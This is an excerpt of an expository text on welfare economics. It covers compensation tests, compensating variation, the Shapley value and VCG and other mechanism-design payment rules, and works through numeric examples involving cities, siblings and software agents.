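To apply Kaldor's test to a real policy, analysts usually estimate each person's compensating variation. For a gainer, this is the largest sum that the person could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. For a loser, it is minus the smallest sum that would make up for the loss. If *v*(*p*, *m*) is the highest utility that a person can reach at prices *p* with income *m*, and a change takes prices and income from *p*₀ and *m*₀ to *p*₁ and *m*₁, then the compensating variation CV satisfies

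*v*(*p*₁, *m*₁ − CV) = *v*(*p*₀, *m*₀).

The equivalent variation EV is the sum that would have done the person as much good as the change, if the change hadn't happened:

*v*(*p*₀, *m*₀ + EV) = *v*(*p*₁, *m*₁).

The usual rule is to approve a change if the compensating variations add up to more than zero. This rule can disagree with Kaldor's test, though it looks like a numerical version of it. Boadway (1974), in *The Welfare Foundations of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, found that the sum can be positive both for a change that only redistributes a fixed stock of goods and for the reverse change.

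For example, the two research teams might have 10 hours of G and 10 of L between them, which they can trade at market prices using hours of L as money. Team 1 starts with all of G and 8 hours of L, and team 2 starts with 2 hours of L, so the payoffs are (28, 4). A reallocation leaves team 1 with 2 hours of G and gives team 2 the rest, for payoffs of (4, 28). Both divisions are efficient, so team 2 can't compensate team 1 for the reallocation and still gain.

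After the reallocation, team 2 holds both kinds of hours and values G at half as much as L, so the market price of G is 0.5. At this price, team 2's hours are worth 14. It needs hours worth only 2 to get its old payoff of 4, so its compensating variation is 12. Team 1's hours are worth 1. It would need 14 hours of G, worth 7, to recover its payoff of 28, so its compensating variation is −6. The sum is +6, so the reallocation appears to be an improvement. For the move back, the price of G is 2, the compensating variations are 24 for team 1 and −12 for team 2, and the sum is +12.

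The mistake is to calculate team 1's compensation as if team 1 could buy 14 hours of G, when only 10 exist. Each person's compensation is calculated at fixed market prices, but those prices would change if everybody tried to spend their compensation.

Blackorby and Donaldson (1990), in *The Case against the Use of the Sum of Compensating Variations*, make four objections to summing compensating variations. First, they reject the ethical judgements behind the sum, which include treating an extra dollar as equally valuable to society whether a rich or a poor person gets it, as Bhattacharya and Komarova (2022) explain in *Incorporating Social Welfare in Program-Evaluation and Treatment Choice*. Second, the sum can be positive when no potential Pareto improvement exists, so the rule can reverse itself even where Kaldor's test doesn't. Third, where the parties can make simple lump-sum payments,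 a positive sum is necessary for a potential Pareto improvement but doesn't guarantee one. Fourth, the reversals and intransitive rankings disappear only if all households have almost identical preferences of a special kind, under which rich and poor would spend an extra dollar in much the same way, and real households differ more than that.

Johansson and Kriström (2022), in *The Boadway Paradox Revisited*, offer a technical fix, which is to calculate the sums in a compensated equilibrium, where prices clear the markets with everyone held to a given level of utility. In the example, the teams would return to the original division, where G costs 2. At that price, team 2 could pay 24 and team 1 would need 24, so the sum is zero, as it should be for a pure transfer. This removes the false gain but doesn't answer the ethical objection, and it requires the analyst to predict prices in a situation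 that never occurs.

### When money is worth the same to everyone

These difficulties disappear if all parties have quasilinear utility in the same numéraire and hold enough of it. Suppose party *i* gets *v*ᵢ(*k*) from option *k* and each unit of money adds 1 to its payoff. Payments between the parties then redistribute the total payoff, *V*(*k*), without changing it.

If a new option's total payoff is larger by *s*, the *n* parties can arrange payments so that each gets its old payoff plus *s*/*n*, which is a Pareto improvement. If the new total is no larger, no payments can produce a Pareto improvement, because a Pareto improvement always raises the total. The new option therefore passes Kaldor's test exactly when its total is larger. Because the test compares totals, two options can't each beat the other, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

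In the two-site example, the totals are 10 for A, 6 for B, 2 for C and 0 for no agreement. The utility frontiers are parallel straight lines, one for each total, so they never cross. Kaldor's test, the double test and Samuelson's test all rank A first. Each city's compensating variation is the change in its payoff (6 for city 1 and −2 for city 2 when the plant moves from B to A), so the two variations add up to the difference between the totals.

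Both conditions matter. If city 1's gain from A consists of jobs and it has only 1 unit of money, the most it can do is pay that unit to city 2. The payoffs are then (7, 3), which leaves city 2 below the 4 it had at B, so the move to A fails Kaldor's test despite A's larger total. A total in money also doesn't measure payoffs if a unit matters more to one city than to the other. Bhattacharya and Komarova call quasilinear preferences, under which a person's demand doesn't depend on income, a restrictive but popular special case. The assumption is probably harmless when the sums are small compared with what the parties own, as with the price of a second-hand bike, but not when a family's house is at stake.

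Designers of software agents can give every agent the same kind of credits and program all the agents to value them equally. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011) studies software agents that exchange indivisible resources, and treats the choice of a welfare measure for a society of these agents as a technical design decision.

Giving all agents the same credits works if one owner runs them. If the agents act for different principals, the credits must buy something the principals want, and a credit may again be worth more to one principal than to another.

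### Compensation that nobody receives

The main moral objection is that the losers gain nothing from a payment they never receive. City 2 is no better off just because city 1 could have paid it. According to the HET Website, the economist Ian Little doubted that people would call a community wealthier if a change made the poor poorer and the rich gained enough to compensate them but did not.

Lozada gives a harsher example, in which a man steals a bicycle worth 100 dollars to its owner and 150 dollars to him. He could pay the owner 100 dollars and still gain 50, so the theft passes Kaldor's test, leaving aside its effect on other people's behaviour. If the thief has only 60 dollars, the same theft fails the test. The test therefore favours people who can afford to pay, whether or not they do.

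Kaldor could answer that his test measures only whether a change enlarges what there is to share, and that the group must decide separately whether to make the change. This defence is fair where the parties value money alike. It is useful for the two cities to know that A is worth 4 more in total than B. But that figure is not a reason for city 2 to accept a loss of 2, and when utility frontiers cross, the test doesn't even measure the size of the gain.

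Hicks himself was uneasy about unpaid compensation. He wrote that economic progress had accumulated a "roll of victims" long enough to give sound policy a bad name. He urged economists to consider every reform together with some measure for compensating its losers, though he didn't think losers should always be compensated, since no principle for deciding this would win general agreement. He thought the argument that people should have allowed for the risk of losing was probably decisive for ordinary changes such as inventions, but that applying it to everything would weaken the case for pursuing efficiency.

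In 1941, Hicks offered another defence, arguing that people who lose from one decision will gain from others if society follows the test consistently. Suppose a group makes 100 decisions like the move from B to A, each equally likely to make a given agent gain 6 or lose 2. The agent gains 2 per decision on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the decisions are independent, its total after 100 has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 40 (4 times the square root of 100). Its chance of an overall loss is 50% after one decision, about 5% after ten and less than one in a million after 100.

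If each agent had a veto instead, the losing agent would block every one of these decisions and everybody would end with 0. So they all have good reason to accept the test in advance, although each will lose about half the time. Schmitz and Zerbe defend cost-benefit analysis in this way, arguing that its proper justification is the Pareto principle applied to a whole portfolio of projects, rather than the possibility of compensation in each one. They add that arranging actual payments can cost so much that a good project becomes a bad one.

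Little objected that nothing guarantees the losers a later gain. With these payoffs, an agent's average payoff is positive only if it gains from more than a quarter of the decisions. An agent that loses every time ends at −200, and one that gains every time ends at 600.

Even equal odds don't help much if the decisions are linked. Suppose one coin toss settles which side an agent will be on in all 100 decisions, perhaps because they all depend on whether the group favours large cities or small ones. The agent's expected total is still 200, but it now has an even chance of ending at 600 or −200, so making many decisions no longer protects it.

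The test can produce permanent losers because it measures gains by what people would pay. A poor principal will usually offer less than a rich one for something that matters equally to both. If the two keep disagreeing, the rich principal's preference will tend to win, and the poor one's losses won't even out. A group that relies on the many-decisions argument therefore needs to track each principal's gains and losses over time, and to notice when the same one repeatedly loses more than it gains.

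## Compensation that is paid and how large it should be

If the gainers fully compensate the losers each time, no principal falls behind, however often it is on the losing side. Payment can also separate the question of which option to choose from the question of who should get how much, as Kaldor wanted.

### How payments change the frontier

Suppose again that the cities have quasilinear utility, so that each unit of money adds 1 to a city's payoff. Money is then the numéraire, the good the cities use to pay each other and measure their gains.

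If the cities choose A and city 1 pays city 2 an amount *t*, the payoffs are (8 − *t*, 2 + *t*). These add up to 10, and the cities can split that total any way they like by choosing *t*. With B they have only 6 to split. For any split under B, there is a payment under A that gives each city 2 more, so they have reason to disagree only about the payment, not the site. B was efficient when the cities could only pick a site, but it isn't once they can also make payments, because A with a payment of 3 gives (5, 5).

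Compensation also removes the need for lotteries. A fair coin toss between the sites has expected payoffs of (5, 3), while choosing A with a payment of 2 gives (6, 4) for certain.

Payments also determine the weights in the weighted sum. The supporting weights for the old frontier from B to A were 1 and 3. Money moves between the cities one for one, so the supporting weights for the new frontier are equal. With any other weights, ever larger payments to the city with the larger weight would keep raising the weighted sum, and no option would maximize it.

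### What an offer to pay reveals

*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a more extreme case. Alice and Bob have to divide 100 tokens and get nothing if they can't agree. Alice can exchange each token for one cent, and Bob for 10 million dollars. Bargaining rules such as the Nash solution ignore the units in which each party measures its payoff, so they treat Alice's potential gain of up to 1 dollar the same as Bob's of up to 1 billion dollars. Each therefore gets 50 tokens, worth 50 cents to Alice and 500 million dollars to Bob.

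Once both ranges are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, nobody can tell whether Bob gets a billion times as much from a token or just uses smaller units. An offer to pay shows which is true. If Bob offers Alice 5 million dollars for one of her tokens, she will accept, and he will still make a profit. The essay therefore recommends that Bob take all the tokens and pay Alice 500 million dollars. The same bargaining rules now lead to this outcome, because on a frontier where money moves one for one, they split the total gain equally.

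One reader objects that an equal split ignores Bob's better exchange rate. The reader thinks 500 million dollars each would obviously be fair if Alice could also get 10 million for each token, but finds it odd to recommend the same split when she can get only a cent. Another reader thinks a purely rational Alice should expect no more than one dollar, the most she could get without a payment. The essayist replies that Alice's cents are irrelevant, since no sensible joint plan would use them, and that the billion dollars exists only if both agree. The essayist adds that Bob should first recover any costs of getting his exchange rate, but had imagined that he was just lucky.

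The offer to pay shows that Bob should have the tokens, but not who should have the billion dollars. Even splitting the gain equally can give different results, depending on how many tokens each of them starts with. If Alice and Bob had already received 50 tokens each, Bob's purchase of hers would create a gain of about 500 million dollars, and splitting that equally would leave Alice with about 250 million and Bob with 750 million.

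### Reaching the largest total through voluntary deals

Agents can find the option with the largest total without a central planner. In *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, Endriss, Maudet, Sadri and Toni study agents that each start with some indivisible resources and make a series of deals. A deal can move any number of resources among any number of agents and include payments that add up to zero. Agents accept a deal only if it makes them strictly better off, though an agent whose resources don't change may break even.

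As with Kaldor's test under quasilinear utility, payments can make a deal acceptable to everyone exactly when it raises the total payoff. Each acceptable deal therefore raises the total, and because the number of possible allocations is finite, the deals must stop. They can't stop below the largest total, because a deal that moves straight to the best allocation would still be acceptable. Any sequence of acceptable deals therefore ends at the largest total, whichever deals come first.

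Without payments, the agents accept only Pareto improvements. Any sequence of such deals ends in a Pareto-efficient allocation, but that allocation may not maximize the agents' total utility. Suppose agent 1 holds a resource worth 4 to it and 7 to agent 2. Agent 2 could buy the resource for 5.5, but if payments aren't possible, agent 1 keeps it.

These results hold only if agents can make complicated deals. Suppose agent 1 holds two resources that are worth 7 to it together, but only 2 and 3 separately. Agent 2 values either one at 3 and the pair at 8. If agent 1 sold one resource, it would lose at least 4 in value and agent 2 would gain only 3, so no price benefits both. Selling both for 7.5 does. Endriss and colleagues prove that deals involving any number of agents and resources can be necessary. If a deal doesn't break up into separate deals among separate groups, then for some preferences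 and some starting allocation, the agents can't reach the best result without that exact deal. This is true with and without payments, even if every agent regards each bundle as simply good or bad.

If each agent's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the separate resources, deals that move one resource at a time lead to the largest total value, provided the agents can pay. If each resource is also worth either 0 or 1 to each agent, they don't need money, because an agent with no use for a resource loses nothing by giving it away.

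The theorem with payments also assumes that agents have enough money and don't miss good deals by hiding their true valuations. It doesn't specify how large the payments should be. If all the agents share equally in the gain from every deal, each ends with its starting payoff plus an equal share of the total gain, so the final payoffs depend heavily on the starting point but not on the order of the deals.

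### Equal shares of the gain

In the two-site example, city 1 pays between 0 and 4, depending on which plausible rule is used. Curello and Jindani propose the Shapley value shown in the table, which depends on the most that each city could have got from any site.

| Rule | Payment from city 1 to city 2 | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation test without payment | 0 | (8, 2) |
| Shapley value of the stand-alone game | 1 | (7, 3) |
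| Equal split of the gain over a coin toss | 2 | (6, 4) |
| Equal split of the gain over no agreement | 3 | (5, 5) |
| Equal split of the gain over B | 4 | (4, 6) |

Under an equal split, each party gets its baseline payoff plus 1/*n* of the surplus. The surplus of A over no agreement is 10, so each city gets 5. If the plant is already at B, the surplus of A over B is only 4, so each city gets 2 more than it gets at B. City 2 ends with 6 instead of 5 because its baseline is 4 higher, while city 1's is only 2 higher.

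With B as the baseline, any payment from 2 to 6 leaves neither city worse off, and the equal split is in the middle of this range. The Shapley payment of 1 is below this range. It would leave City 2 with 3, down from 4, so City 2 would veto the move if it could.

The baseline should depend on what would really happen without a deal on payments. If the government will build a plant even without such a deal, (0, 0) is an odd baseline. Babaioff and Feige (2019), in *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare*, start from whatever the parties would do if they couldn't pay each other. If the cities would toss a coin, the baseline is (5, 3), and splitting the remaining gain of 2 equally leads to a payment of 2.

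They illustrate why this matters with three students who rent a flat together. In a version with round numbers, students 1 and 2 both want room 1, which is worth 900 dollars to student 1 and 800 to student 2. Room 2 is worth 100 to student 1 and 200 to student 2, and room 3 is worth nothing to either. Student 3 values room 3 at 600, room 2 at 400 and room 1 at nothing. If the students choose in random order, student 3 always gets room 3. Students 1 and 2 each have an even chance of getting room 1 or room 2, so each can expect a room worth 500 dollars on average. Always giving room 1 to student 1 would raise the expected total value for the three students by 100 dollars.

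A common approach is to choose payments so that no student envies another's room and payment. For instance, student 1 could pay 467 dollars, with 233 going to each of the others. Students 1 and 2 are then left with 433 dollars each, which is less than they expected from choosing in random order. Student 3 receives 233 dollars even though she has the room she would have had anyway.

Babaioff and Feige therefore add a ceiling, so that no party or group may end with more than it would get from its own favourite option without payments. Nobody may end below the baseline either. Within these limits, the parties share the gain as equally as possible. Student 3 keeps her 600, and student 1 pays student 2 enough to leave both with 550. The argument for the ceiling is that a party can ask for compensation because the group didn't choose its favourite option, but it can't have lost more than that option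 was worth to it.

City 2 would get 4 from its favourite site, so the ceiling limits the payment to 2. An equal split measured from no agreement exceeds this limit, since it gives city 2 more than any site would. But if the cities will get nothing unless both agree, city 2 is also giving up a veto and can reasonably ask for something in return, which the ceiling doesn't allow for. If the plant already stands at B, city 2 is at its ceiling from the start, so city 1 gets the whole gain of 4 and city 2 has no reason to agree to the move.

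With three or more parties, the limits can also conflict. Suppose one party would lose 1 from a project, two others would each gain 1, and the baseline is 0 for all. The loser and either gainer would together get 0 from the project, so the ceiling limits each such pair to a total of 0. Since nobody may end below the baseline, all three must end with exactly 0, although the project creates a surplus of 1.

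### Stand-alone claims and the Shapley value

Curello and Jindani use stand-alone claims instead of a baseline. A group's stand-alone claim is the largest total payoff its members could get if the choice ignored everyone else. City 1's claim is 8 (from A), city 2's is 4 (from B), and their joint claim is 10. The separate claims add up to 12, so the cities can't both get what they claim.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing what a coalition earns, resolves such conflicts by averaging. Imagine that the parties arrive one at a time in a random order, and that each receives the amount by which its arrival raises the claim of those present. If city 1 arrives first, it gets 8 and city 2 adds 2. If city 2 arrives first, it gets 4 and city 1 adds 6. The averages are 7 and 3, so city 1 pays 1. In general, if *c*(*S*) is the claim of group *S*, the payoff of party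 *i* among *n* parties is

*u*ᵢ = (1/*n*) × Σ [*c*(*S* ∪ *i*) − *c*(*S*)] / *C*(*n* − 1, |*S*|).

The sum covers every group *S* that doesn't contain *i*, including the empty group, whose claim is 0. |*S*| is the number of members in *S*, and *C*(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of groups of that size that don't contain *i*.

With two cities, the outcome would be (8, 2) if city 1 had the right to choose the site. If city 2 had that right and sold it at the lowest price it would accept, the outcome would be (6, 4). The Shapley value is halfway between these two outcomes.

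The calculation is longer with three parties. Suppose three siblings inherit equal shares in a house worth 300 to the first, 270 to the second and 240 to the third. The third sibling adds 240 to the claim only by arriving first, which has probability 1/3, so she gets 80. The second adds 270 by arriving first, also with probability 1/3, and 30 by arriving when only the third is already there, which has probability 1/6. The second therefore gets 90 + 5 = 95. The first sibling takes the house, pays the others 95 and 80, and keeps a gain of 125.

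Usually one owner buys out the others at the market price. If the price is 240, the buyer pays each of the others 80. The second sibling would gain 110 as the buyer and only 80 as a seller, so both she and the first would want to buy, and the price doesn't determine which of them gets to. Splitting the full 300 equally gives each sibling 100. If they would otherwise draw lots for the house, splitting the gain over that baseline equally gives them 110, 100 and 90.

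The rule also applies to options with costs, in which case each group's claim is the most it could get after paying the full cost itself. In one of Curello and Jindani's examples, the cities must pay for the plant themselves. City 1 could get at most 7 if it paid for its favourite plant by itself, city 2 could get at most 5, and the two together could get 10. The rule gives city 1 a payoff of 6 and city 2 a payoff of 4, which the cities achieve by building a large plant at A, with city 1 paying the whole cost.

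### Six axioms and reasons to refuse them

Curello and Jindani prove that, when the options involve no costs of this kind, the Shapley value of the stand-alone game is the only rule that satisfies six axioms:

- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to the largest total that any option offers.
- Anonymity: the result doesn't depend on the parties' names.
- Dummy property: a party that gets 0 from every efficient option ends with 0.
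- Continuity: a small change in the available payoffs changes the result by at most a fixed multiple of it.
- Additivity: solving two independent problems together gives the same payoffs as solving them separately and adding the results.
- Monotonicity: if one party's payoff from an option rises and the others' payoffs from it stay the same, that party doesn't end up worse off.

Christopher Chambers and Jerry Green had already shown that efficiency, continuity and additivity restrict the rule to a combination of groups' claims, but within a group one member's payoff can count for more than another's. Monotonicity rules out these unequal weights. Anonymity and the dummy property then determine how much each group's claim counts.

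A supporter of equal shares would reject the dummy property. Splitting the largest total equally, with (0, 0) as the baseline, satisfies the other five axioms and violates only this one, because it gives a share to parties that have nothing to gain from any efficient option. Whether the payment in the two-site example should be 1 or 3 therefore depends on whether one accepts this axiom. Alice is almost a dummy, since her claim to the tokens is one dollar and Bob's is a billion. The Shapley value gives her 50 cents, whereas the essay gave her 500 million dollars. The dummy property is convincing when applied to a bystander, but much less so when applied to Alice, because Bob would get nothing without her agreement.

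Monotonicity allows an option that nobody would choose to increase the payment. Suppose the cities could also build a plant that would give city 2 a payoff of 5 and do 100 worth of damage to city 1. Nobody would build it, but it raises city 2's best possible payoff from 4 to 5 and the payment from 1 to 1.5. *Compensatory Transfers in Two-Player Decision Problems* (Green, 2005) describes a family of rules that can discount claims based on such options. Each party's claim is what it would gain from another option, minus *t* times the total payoff that the option would waste. City 2 would gain 2 from B, and B wastes 4, so its claim is 2 − 4*t*. City 1 already has its favourite site and claims nothing. City 1 pays the average of the two claims, 1 − 2*t*, which falls from 1 when *t* is 0 to 0 when *t* is 1/2. At *t* = 1/4 it pays 0.5, and the harmful plant doesn't change the payment.

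Such a penalty breaks monotonicity. If city 1's payoff from B rose from 2 to 3, B would waste less, city 2's claim would be stronger, and city 1 would have to pay about 0.63 instead of 0.5. City 1 would be worse off because an option it doesn't want had become better for it. This is strange, but perhaps less strange than paying for the threat of a plant that nobody would build.

Additivity prevents a group from using one decision to make up for another. If the government also built an airport worth 10 to city 2 and nothing to city 1, city 1 would still have to pay 1 for the power plant. Someone who cares about how the cities fare overall would probably drop that payment. Anonymity is reasonable for siblings with equal shares in a house, but not if one of them had inherited a larger share than the others.

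The missing baseline is a more fundamental limitation, and giving up one of the axioms wouldn't remove it. Curello and Jindani describe a problem only by the payoffs available, so their rule gives (7, 3) whether the plant is still to be built or already stands at B. Babaioff and Feige make the same criticism of the Shapley value. Ignoring the baseline seems acceptable for a new plant, when neither city has anything to lose yet, but a city that already has a plant can expect enough compensation to leave it no worse off.

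Their theorem also assumes the cities' preferences are known. If city 2's agent could claim, without being contradicted, that B was worth 6 to the city instead of 4, the payment would rise from 1 to 2.

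## Why compensation is hard to carry out

A rule that compensates losers gives them a reason to overstate their losses, as city 2 could do under the Shapley value or an equal split over B. Economists have found payment rules that make honest reporting each agent's best choice whatever the others report, but in general the money from these payments can't be used to compensate the losers.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

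The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism takes its name from three economists, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Every agent reports what each option is worth to it, and the mechanism selects the option with the largest reported total. Each agent then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others. In Clarke's version, which Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025) set out in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, agent *i* pays

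*p*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ,

where *M*ᵢ is the largest total that the other agents could get from any option and *W*ᵢ is their total from the winning option.

In the two-site example, honest reports make A the winner with a total of 10. Without city 1, city 2 would have got 4 from B. It gets 2 from A, so city 1 pays the difference of 2. City 2 pays nothing, because city 1 gets its favourite site anyway. The payment goes to an outsider, such as the government, so city 1 ends up with 6 and city 2 with 2.

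Honesty is in an agent's interest because its final payoff is its own value from the winning option, plus the others' reported total for that option, minus an amount its own report can't affect. The agent therefore wants the option with the largest total, and the mechanism selects that option if the agent is honest. If city 2 reported that B was worth 9, B would win by 11 to 10. City 2 would get its true value of 4 but owe 6, because city 1's payoff would fall from 8 to 2.

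Suppose city 1's payment goes to city 2 as compensation. City 2 then receives its reported value for B minus 2, so it can raise its payment by overstating that value. If it reports just under 8, A still wins narrowly and city 2 collects almost 6, nearly three times its true loss. City 1 keeps little more than 2. City 2 can do this safely only if it knows city 1's values, because B wins if city 2 reports more than 8. Without that knowledge, it has to weigh a larger payment against the risk of changing the outcome.

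### Balancing the budget

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in the late 1970s that no mechanism is efficient, strategyproof and budget-balanced if agents can have any values for the options.

*Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) notes that an efficient and strategyproof mechanism must be a Groves mechanism. In such a mechanism, each agent receives the others' reported total from the winning option and pays an amount that depends only on the others' reports. In the two-city example, the amounts received add up to the largest total, so the amounts paid must add up to it too for the budget to balance. One payment depends only on city 1's report and the other only on city 2's, so a change in city 2's report must change the largest total by the same amount whatever city 1 reports. But if city 2's value for B rises from 4 to 10, the largest total rises by 2, from 10 to 12. If city 1 valued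 both sites at 2, the same change would raise it by 6, from 6 to 12, so no pair of payment rules can fit both cases.

Some of the money can go back to the agents, as long as no agent's rebate depends on its own report, as *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2012) explains. Suppose ten agents bid for a processor slot, and the three highest bids are 100, 90 and 80. The highest bidder wins and pays 90. The Bailey–Cavallo rule gives each agent a tenth of the second-highest bid among the other nine, which is 8 for each of the top two bidders and 9 for everyone else. The agents get back 88 of the 90. If there were only two bidders, they would get nothing back. *On Optimal Linear Redistribution of VCG Payments in Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects* (2008) points out that no scheme of this kind can return all the money in every case.

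Another method, which also goes back to Green and Laffont, gives up some efficiency. It picks one agent at random, ignores that agent's report and gives it whatever the others pay. If there are only two cities, the other city gets its favourite site, so the method amounts to a coin toss between A and B. With a hundred agents, ignoring one report will seldom change the choice. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) likewise finds that the theorem isn't very restrictive for large groups.

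A group can also settle for a weaker requirement, Bayesian incentive compatibility. Honesty then only has to be each agent's best choice on average, when the other agents are honest and everybody knows how likely each set of values is. In 1979, Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found an efficient mechanism with a balanced budget that meets this requirement. Each agent receives a payment equal to the value that the others can expect given its report, and the others share the cost of this payment. However, *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* notes that some agents may do worse than if they had stayed out, so the mechanism suits a group that can require its members to take part.

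Kavner (2026) instead gives up strategyproofness in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*. In his example, five agents vote under a consensus rule, which keeps a default option unless everyone ranks another option first. Compared with the default, the other option is worth 8 more to agent 5 and the same to agent 2, while agents 1, 3 and 4 would lose 2, 1 and 1. Agent 5 promises to compensate them in full, with 4 in total, if the other option wins. Everyone then votes for it, and no group can gain by changing its votes or promises. Kavner proves that an arrangement like this always exists under the consensus rule and always selects an option with the largest total value.

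His proof takes the payoffs as given. If agent 1 could convincingly claim a loss of 5 instead of 2, agent 5 would have to promise 7 in total. It would still gain 1 from the deal, so it would have reason to pay.

### When either side can refuse

Private information does more damage when agents are free to refuse a deal. Suppose the plant already stands at B and the cities are discussing whether to move it to A. City 2 is like a seller, since it can ask a price for its consent. City 1 knows only its own gain, and city 2 knows only its own loss.

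Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can meet all of the following conditions:

- The plant moves exactly when city 1's gain exceeds city 2's loss.
- Honesty is each city's best choice on average.
- Neither city expects to lose by taking part.
- No money comes from outside.

Their theorem assumes that the gain and the loss are independent and that everybody knows how likely each value is. It also requires the ranges of possible gains and losses to overlap, and every value in each range to be possible. If everyone knew that city 1 would gain at least 5 and city 2 would lose at most 3, a fixed payment of 4 would always work.

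Ng and colleagues describe a version of VCG that keeps both sides honest by having the buyer pay the seller's value and the seller receive the buyer's value. Suppose the move is worth 6 to city 1 and imposes a cost of 2 on city 2. City 1 pays 2 and city 2 receives 6. Each city gains 4, but the move creates only 4 in total, so an outsider has to supply the other 4.

How much the cities lose without an outsider depends on the likely values of the gain and the loss. Suppose each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The best feasible mechanism moves the plant only if the gain exceeds the loss by at least 2.5. Let *d* be the gain minus the loss, divided by 10. Its density is 1 − *d* for positive values. In units of 10, the expected net gain from moving the plant whenever the gain exceeds the loss is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. The mechanism achieves the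 part from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64. This is 27/32 of the possible net gain, or about 84%.

The sealed-bid program in Cognizant's demonstration, which sets the price at the midpoint of the two figures, can achieve this result even though both sides misreport. In an equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out in 1983, city 1 offers two thirds of its gain plus 0.83, and city 2 asks for two thirds of its loss plus 2.5. With a gain of 6 and a loss of 2, city 1 offers 4.83 and city 2 asks for 3.83, so the plant moves and city 1 pays 4.33. If the loss were 4, city 2 would ask for 5.17, which is more than city 1's offer, and the plant would not move even though the move would have produced a net gain of 2.

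With other distributions, the best mechanism can do much worse. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that it always secures at least half of the possible gains, and for some distributions no more than half. Earlier results had put the worst case between 32% and 74%.

Simpler arrangements, such as a fixed payment, can also do fairly well. If city 2's median loss is no greater than city 1's median gain, any fixed payment between these medians secures at least half of the possible gains, according to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026). In the uniform case, a payment of 5 secures 75%, and neither city has a reason to lie, since each only accepts or refuses. This payment would allow the move with a gain of 6 and a loss of 4, but not one with a gain of 4.5 and a loss of 0.5.

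The problem also shrinks in larger markets. If *k* trades are profitable, a mechanism can leave out the least profitable one and use its values to set prices for the others. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* states that this mechanism achieves at least 1 − 1/*k* of the possible gains, so ten profitable trades yield at least 90%. With only one profitable trade, as between the two cities, the guaranteed share is zero.

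### Agents that try to help each other

In the preprint *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) examine whether strategic misreporting is a problem only among selfish agents. They study the Berge equilibrium, in which the other agents do the best they can for each agent, given that agent's message. In the prisoner's dilemma, two selfish players betray each other, although both would do better by cooperating. Altruism of this kind leads both to cooperate.

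Savva and colleagues' main theorem concerns a designer who doesn't know the agents' preferences and has to allow for every possible ranking of a finite set of options, without ties. The designer wants a rule that never selects an option if there is another that everyone prefers, and a mechanism that fully implements the rule, meaning that its equilibrium outcomes are exactly the options the rule selects, whatever the rankings. The theorem states that in Berge equilibrium, only a dictatorial rule, which always selects one fixed agent's favourite, can meet these conditions, however many agents there are. With selfish agents in Nash equilibrium, the same result holds only when there are two.

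For example, under the king-maker rule, agent 1 names one of the other agents, who then chooses the option. This works with three selfish agents. Suppose agent 2 likes *a* best and agent 3 likes *b* best, so the rule allows either, while agent 1 ranks *b* last and agent 3 ranks *a* last. In a Berge equilibrium that leads to *b*, the others must be unable to give agent 1 anything better than *b* once it sends its message. Since *b* is agent 1's worst option, that message forces the outcome to be *b*. Likewise, agent 3's message in an equilibrium that leads to *a* forces the outcome to be *a*. If both agents send these messages at the same time, the outcome would have to be both *a* and *b*, which is impossible.

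The model has no money, so the theorem doesn't show that altruistic agents can't compensate one another. The theorem also depends on allowing every ranking. Savva and colleagues find that if everyone would rather have any partner than stay single, a mechanism can implement the set of stable matchings. (A matching is stable if nobody wants to leave it, either to be single or to join a new partner.) In research they cite, people simply give some weight to others' payoffs, and more altruism tends to bring spending on public goods closer to the efficient level. An assistant that cares about other people's principals would probably resemble these people more than the agents in a Berge equilibrium.

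### Obstacles that honesty doesn't remove

An agent can change the facts instead of misreporting them. If the two cities split their gain over no agreement equally, each ends with 5. Suppose city 2 commits itself to damming a shared river if the talks fail, which would make city 1 lose 4 and city 2 lose 1. The baseline falls to (−4, −1), and an equal split of the gain now leaves city 1 with 3.5 and city 2 with 6.5. City 2 gains 1.5 without building the dam. Similarly, an assistant that expects compensation for moving errands could fill its principal's calendar with them before a meeting is proposed. The best response is to fix the baseline at a date before anyone expected compensation and ignore later threats. The drawback is that anyone who took on a real commitment after that date would get nothing for giving it up.

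Some gainers can't afford to pay. A start-up might want a processor slot whose present holder would lose 200 dollars by giving it up. The start-up has only 50 dollars now, but the slot would bring it 1,000 dollars if its product succeeds, which has an even chance of happening. It could promise the holder 400 dollars if the product succeeds. The promise is worth 200 dollars on average, and the start-up would keep 600 dollars from a success. This works only if the holder can bear the risk and somebody will enforce the promise. It doesn't help when the gain doesn't produce money, as when a poor patient needs an earlier appointment. Then either a third party has to pay or the group has to decide whether the patient's need justifies an uncompensated loss.

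Money can't make up for every loss. If site A contains a family's graves, the family may honestly say that no sum would be enough, and full compensation is then impossible however much everyone else would gain. The group can respond to such claims by removing A from the feasible set, but an agent could then call every inconvenience priceless. Scheduling assistants could let each person block a few slots absolutely and require them to put a price on the rest. This limit is crude, since some people really do have more commitments than others that money can't replace.

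A bargain may harm people who take no part in it. Suppose a village downwind of site A would lose 5 if the plant were at A and nothing if it were at B. The cities still prefer A, which is worth 10 to them, over B, which is worth 6. With the village's loss included, A is worth only 5, less than B. Arthur Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the harm, which would make A worth 5 to the cities and lead them to choose B. Ng and colleagues point out that the taxing authority must know the size of the harm fairly accurately and be able to collect the tax.

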